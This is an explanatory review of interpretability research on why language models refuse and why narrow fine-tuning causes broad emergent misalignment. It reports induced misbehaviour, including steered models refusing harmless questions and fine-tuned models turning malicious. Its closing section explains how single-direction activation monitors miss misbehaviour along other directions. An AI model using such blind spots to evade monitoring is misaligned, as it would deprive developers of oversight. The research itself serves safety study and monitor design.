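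The late component probably has more to do with the wording of a refusal than with its cause. The model must detect that a person is fictional, or that a request invades someone's privacy, before it can refuse for that reason. The knowledge probe transferred poorly even in the early layers, so the activations differed well before the last layers. More plausibly, separate detectors lead to a shared tendency to refuse, and the grounds for refusal then shape the wording.

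Khindkar and Povarova found less overlap between refusals of harmful requests and refusals to reveal the model's own instructions. In Gemma 2, which Son and colleagues also used, the directions for the two kinds of refusal had a cosine similarity of only 0.25. Each kind depended mainly on its own features in a middle layer. The features for questions about the model itself mattered from an early layer onwards, while those for harm began to matter only in the middle. Khindkar and Povarova think this favours two separate mechanisms over two detectors that feed one shared mechanism. In a late layer, however, the harm features affected both kinds of refusal, so the mechanisms may merge near the end.

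They also added the harm direction while the model was answering questions about its own instructions. It kept refusing, but words such as "dangerous" and "illegal" rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with at most 2.2 for random directions. The reverse experiment had a much smaller effect. When they instead turned up the harm features on 50 harmless questions, the model refused eight of them and warned in one reply that learning a language was potentially dangerous.

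This study used only 10 prompts of each type to find the directions and 10 to 20 to test most of the effects, so its account of the layers is tentative. The study doesn't directly contradict Son and colleagues, because the two studies compared different pairs of refusal types. Refusals for lack of knowledge and for safety could have more in common than refusals about harm and about the model's own instructions.

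### Whether "refusal" names one effect

Someone could say that "refusal", like "similarity" in figures and colours, is one name for several effects, each with its own cause. Aristotle's method requires a reason for separating them other than their different causes, and here the refusals also have different remedies. If a request is incomplete, the user can supply the missing detail. If a model can't transcribe a recording because it doesn't accept sound, the user can choose one that does. Neither remedy makes a request for help with a crime acceptable. We can therefore tell these refusals apart without looking inside the model.

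Even with this split, refusal seems to have a shared core as well as causes specific to each kind. The shared component is a good candidate in many cases for explaining why a model apologised instead of answering. To explain why it refused one request but answered a similar one, we have to mention whatever detected the difference, which varies with the kind of refusal. The core is better established within the safety group than across all 11 kinds, and researchers have yet to show that mistaken refusals share it.

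### One persona or many bad habits

The same question arises for emergent misalignment, a trait that nobody intended. Jan Betley and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned (trained further) to write insecure code also behaved badly on questions unrelated to code. Edward Turner and colleagues later produced the effect by fine-tuning on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports. Narrow training data led to broad misbehaviour, which suggests that something general has changed inside the model.

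*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reviews the 2025 evidence for a common cause. Anna Soligo and colleagues compared the activations behind aligned and misaligned answers, and found that models fine-tuned on different data had very similar misalignment directions, mostly with cosine similarities above 0.8. A direction from one model could also reduce misbehaviour in another. Miles Wang and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find "persona" features that changed with the fine-tuning and could increase or reduce the misbehaviour.

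*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) describes the explanation that these features suggest. A model already has representations of harmful personas from its earlier training, and training on bad data may strengthen one of them. A model that learned to give bad medical advice by acting like a malicious person would also give bad financial advice. The persona would be a single core cause, since one change would explain many kinds of misbehaviour.

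Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for common components as well as directions. They fine-tuned one small model, Qwen2.5-3B, separately on the medical, financial and sports data. In each version, they ranked 368 attention heads by how far each moved the original model's activations towards misalignment. Three heads were in the top five for all three versions. Three random lists of five would almost never have even one head in common.

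They then replaced the output of each version's top five heads with the output of the same heads in the original model:

| Fine-tuned on | Misaligned answers before | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The three shared heads were also partly interchangeable. When Haseeb and Tahir moved the heads' output from one version into another, it restored 59 to 119 per cent of the effect that the second version's own heads had on its preference for misaligned answers.

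This is good evidence of a shared cause, but within narrow limits. The final tests used only nine prompts, and the medically trained version still gave more than half as many misaligned answers as before, so other components must contribute. The three versions also started from the same model and were all trained on advice or recommendations.

### When the training data is not advice

Li and colleagues tested whether the shared direction survives a change in the training data. They rewrote data from one format to another while keeping its content, for example turning harmful medical advice into computer code that gave the same advice. Switching from advice or conversation to code, or from code to advice, changed how misaligned the models became, and the code versions produced much less misalignment. The team then compared misalignment directions across training sets:

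| Model | Training sets compared | Mean cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 |

Training sets in an advice or chat format produced similar directions even when their content differed, and changing the format made the directions diverge. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medically trained Olmo model made the model misbehave more often, whereas removing its own direction reduced its misbehaviour.

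Some of the divergence may come from the measurements. A model that rarely misbehaves gives few misaligned answers for calculating a direction, so the estimate is noisier. If a model trained on code also gives answers that look more like code, its direction may partly represent that style. These problems could make the directions look less similar, but they don't easily explain why removing one model's direction made another behave worse.

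Li and colleagues also argue against the persona account with an experiment on which prompts produce misbehaviour. They measured how far each test prompt was from the average training prompt in the model's activations before fine-tuning. The closer a prompt was to the training data, the more the fine-tuned model tended to misbehave, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and misbehaviour across 12 combinations of model and data. Models that were only instructed to play an evil character showed no such trend.

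The trend makes a complete switch to an evil persona unlikely but doesn't rule out a shared persona feature. Fine-tuning might make the feature respond more strongly to prompts that resemble the training data. Distance from that data would then predict where the feature becomes active, and the feature would still cause the misbehaviour. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) offers some support for a common change, since fine-tuning shifted activations in moderately to highly similar ways for training prompts and unrelated test prompts.

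"Misalignment" may also cover several effects. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured eight kinds of misbehaviour in eight models, using 13 fine-tuning datasets. Models with similar overall rates of misbehaviour could differ greatly in which kinds they showed. A single persona that varied only in strength would not easily produce these differences, so the data must affect the kind of misbehaviour as well as its amount.

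Small differences in the data matter too. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, one subset of 5 per cent of the harmful data led to misaligned answers up to 60 per cent of the time, while another subset of the same size led to only 20 per cent. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to correct misaligned models almost at once, but that this apparent correction was largely due to a difference in answer length.

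The misbehaviour of models trained on bad advice therefore probably has a shared cause, along with others specific to the training data. There is little reason to think the same cause applies to models trained on insecure code, although their misbehaviour has the same name.

### What a monitor on one feature would miss

A developer might want to watch a model's activations for signs of misbehaviour, and the simplest monitor watches one direction. Its score is the projection φᵀh of the activations onto that direction, with φ scaled to length 1, and a high enough score raises an alarm. Suppose a behaviour moves the activations a distance k along another direction, ψ. The score then changes by

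k φᵀψ = k cos(φ, ψ)

The cosine therefore gives the share of the signal that the monitor registers. Suppose the developer sets the alarm at half the usual shift. A monitor built from Olmo's medical direction would detect an equal shift in the financial direction, because it would register 0.77 of the signal. It would register almost none of a shift in the insecure-code direction, where the cosine is −0.04.

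Testing the monitor only on the kind of case it was built for would not reveal this. Son and colleagues' knowledge probe was right at least 95 per cent of the time on knowledge refusals but only about 60 per cent of the time on safety refusals, so a developer who tested it only on knowledge refusals would think it excellent. When a monitor detects nothing, that is evidence that a behaviour is absent only if the behaviour would have activated the feature.

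A feature that many cases share causes the opposite problem. If a monitor tracks the common part of refusal, its score may rise both when someone asks for help with a crime and when someone misspells the name of a town, and the score doesn't distinguish between these causes. Counting how often users make dangerous requests would require a feature closer to the detection of harm.

Developers can monitor several features, but this produces more false alarms. If 11 monitors each raise a false alarm on 1 per cent of harmless prompts, and their errors are independent, about 10 per cent of harmless prompts (1 − 0.99¹¹) will set off at least one monitor. Monitors with a common component would make some of the same errors, so the combined rate would be lower, but they would also add less coverage.

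Monitors may need new checks after every round of training, because the direction that matters can depend on the data. Watching the training itself is not an easy substitute, since *An Emergent Mirage* found that internal signals, such as changes in the direction of weight updates, did not reliably coincide with changes in behaviour.

Developers can estimate what a monitor will miss by building it without examples of one kind of misbehaviour, then testing it on that kind. Li and colleagues' results suggest leaving out a whole format, such as code, as well as a topic. A monitor built from medical advice and tested on financial advice would probably pass but could still miss a model trained on insecure code.
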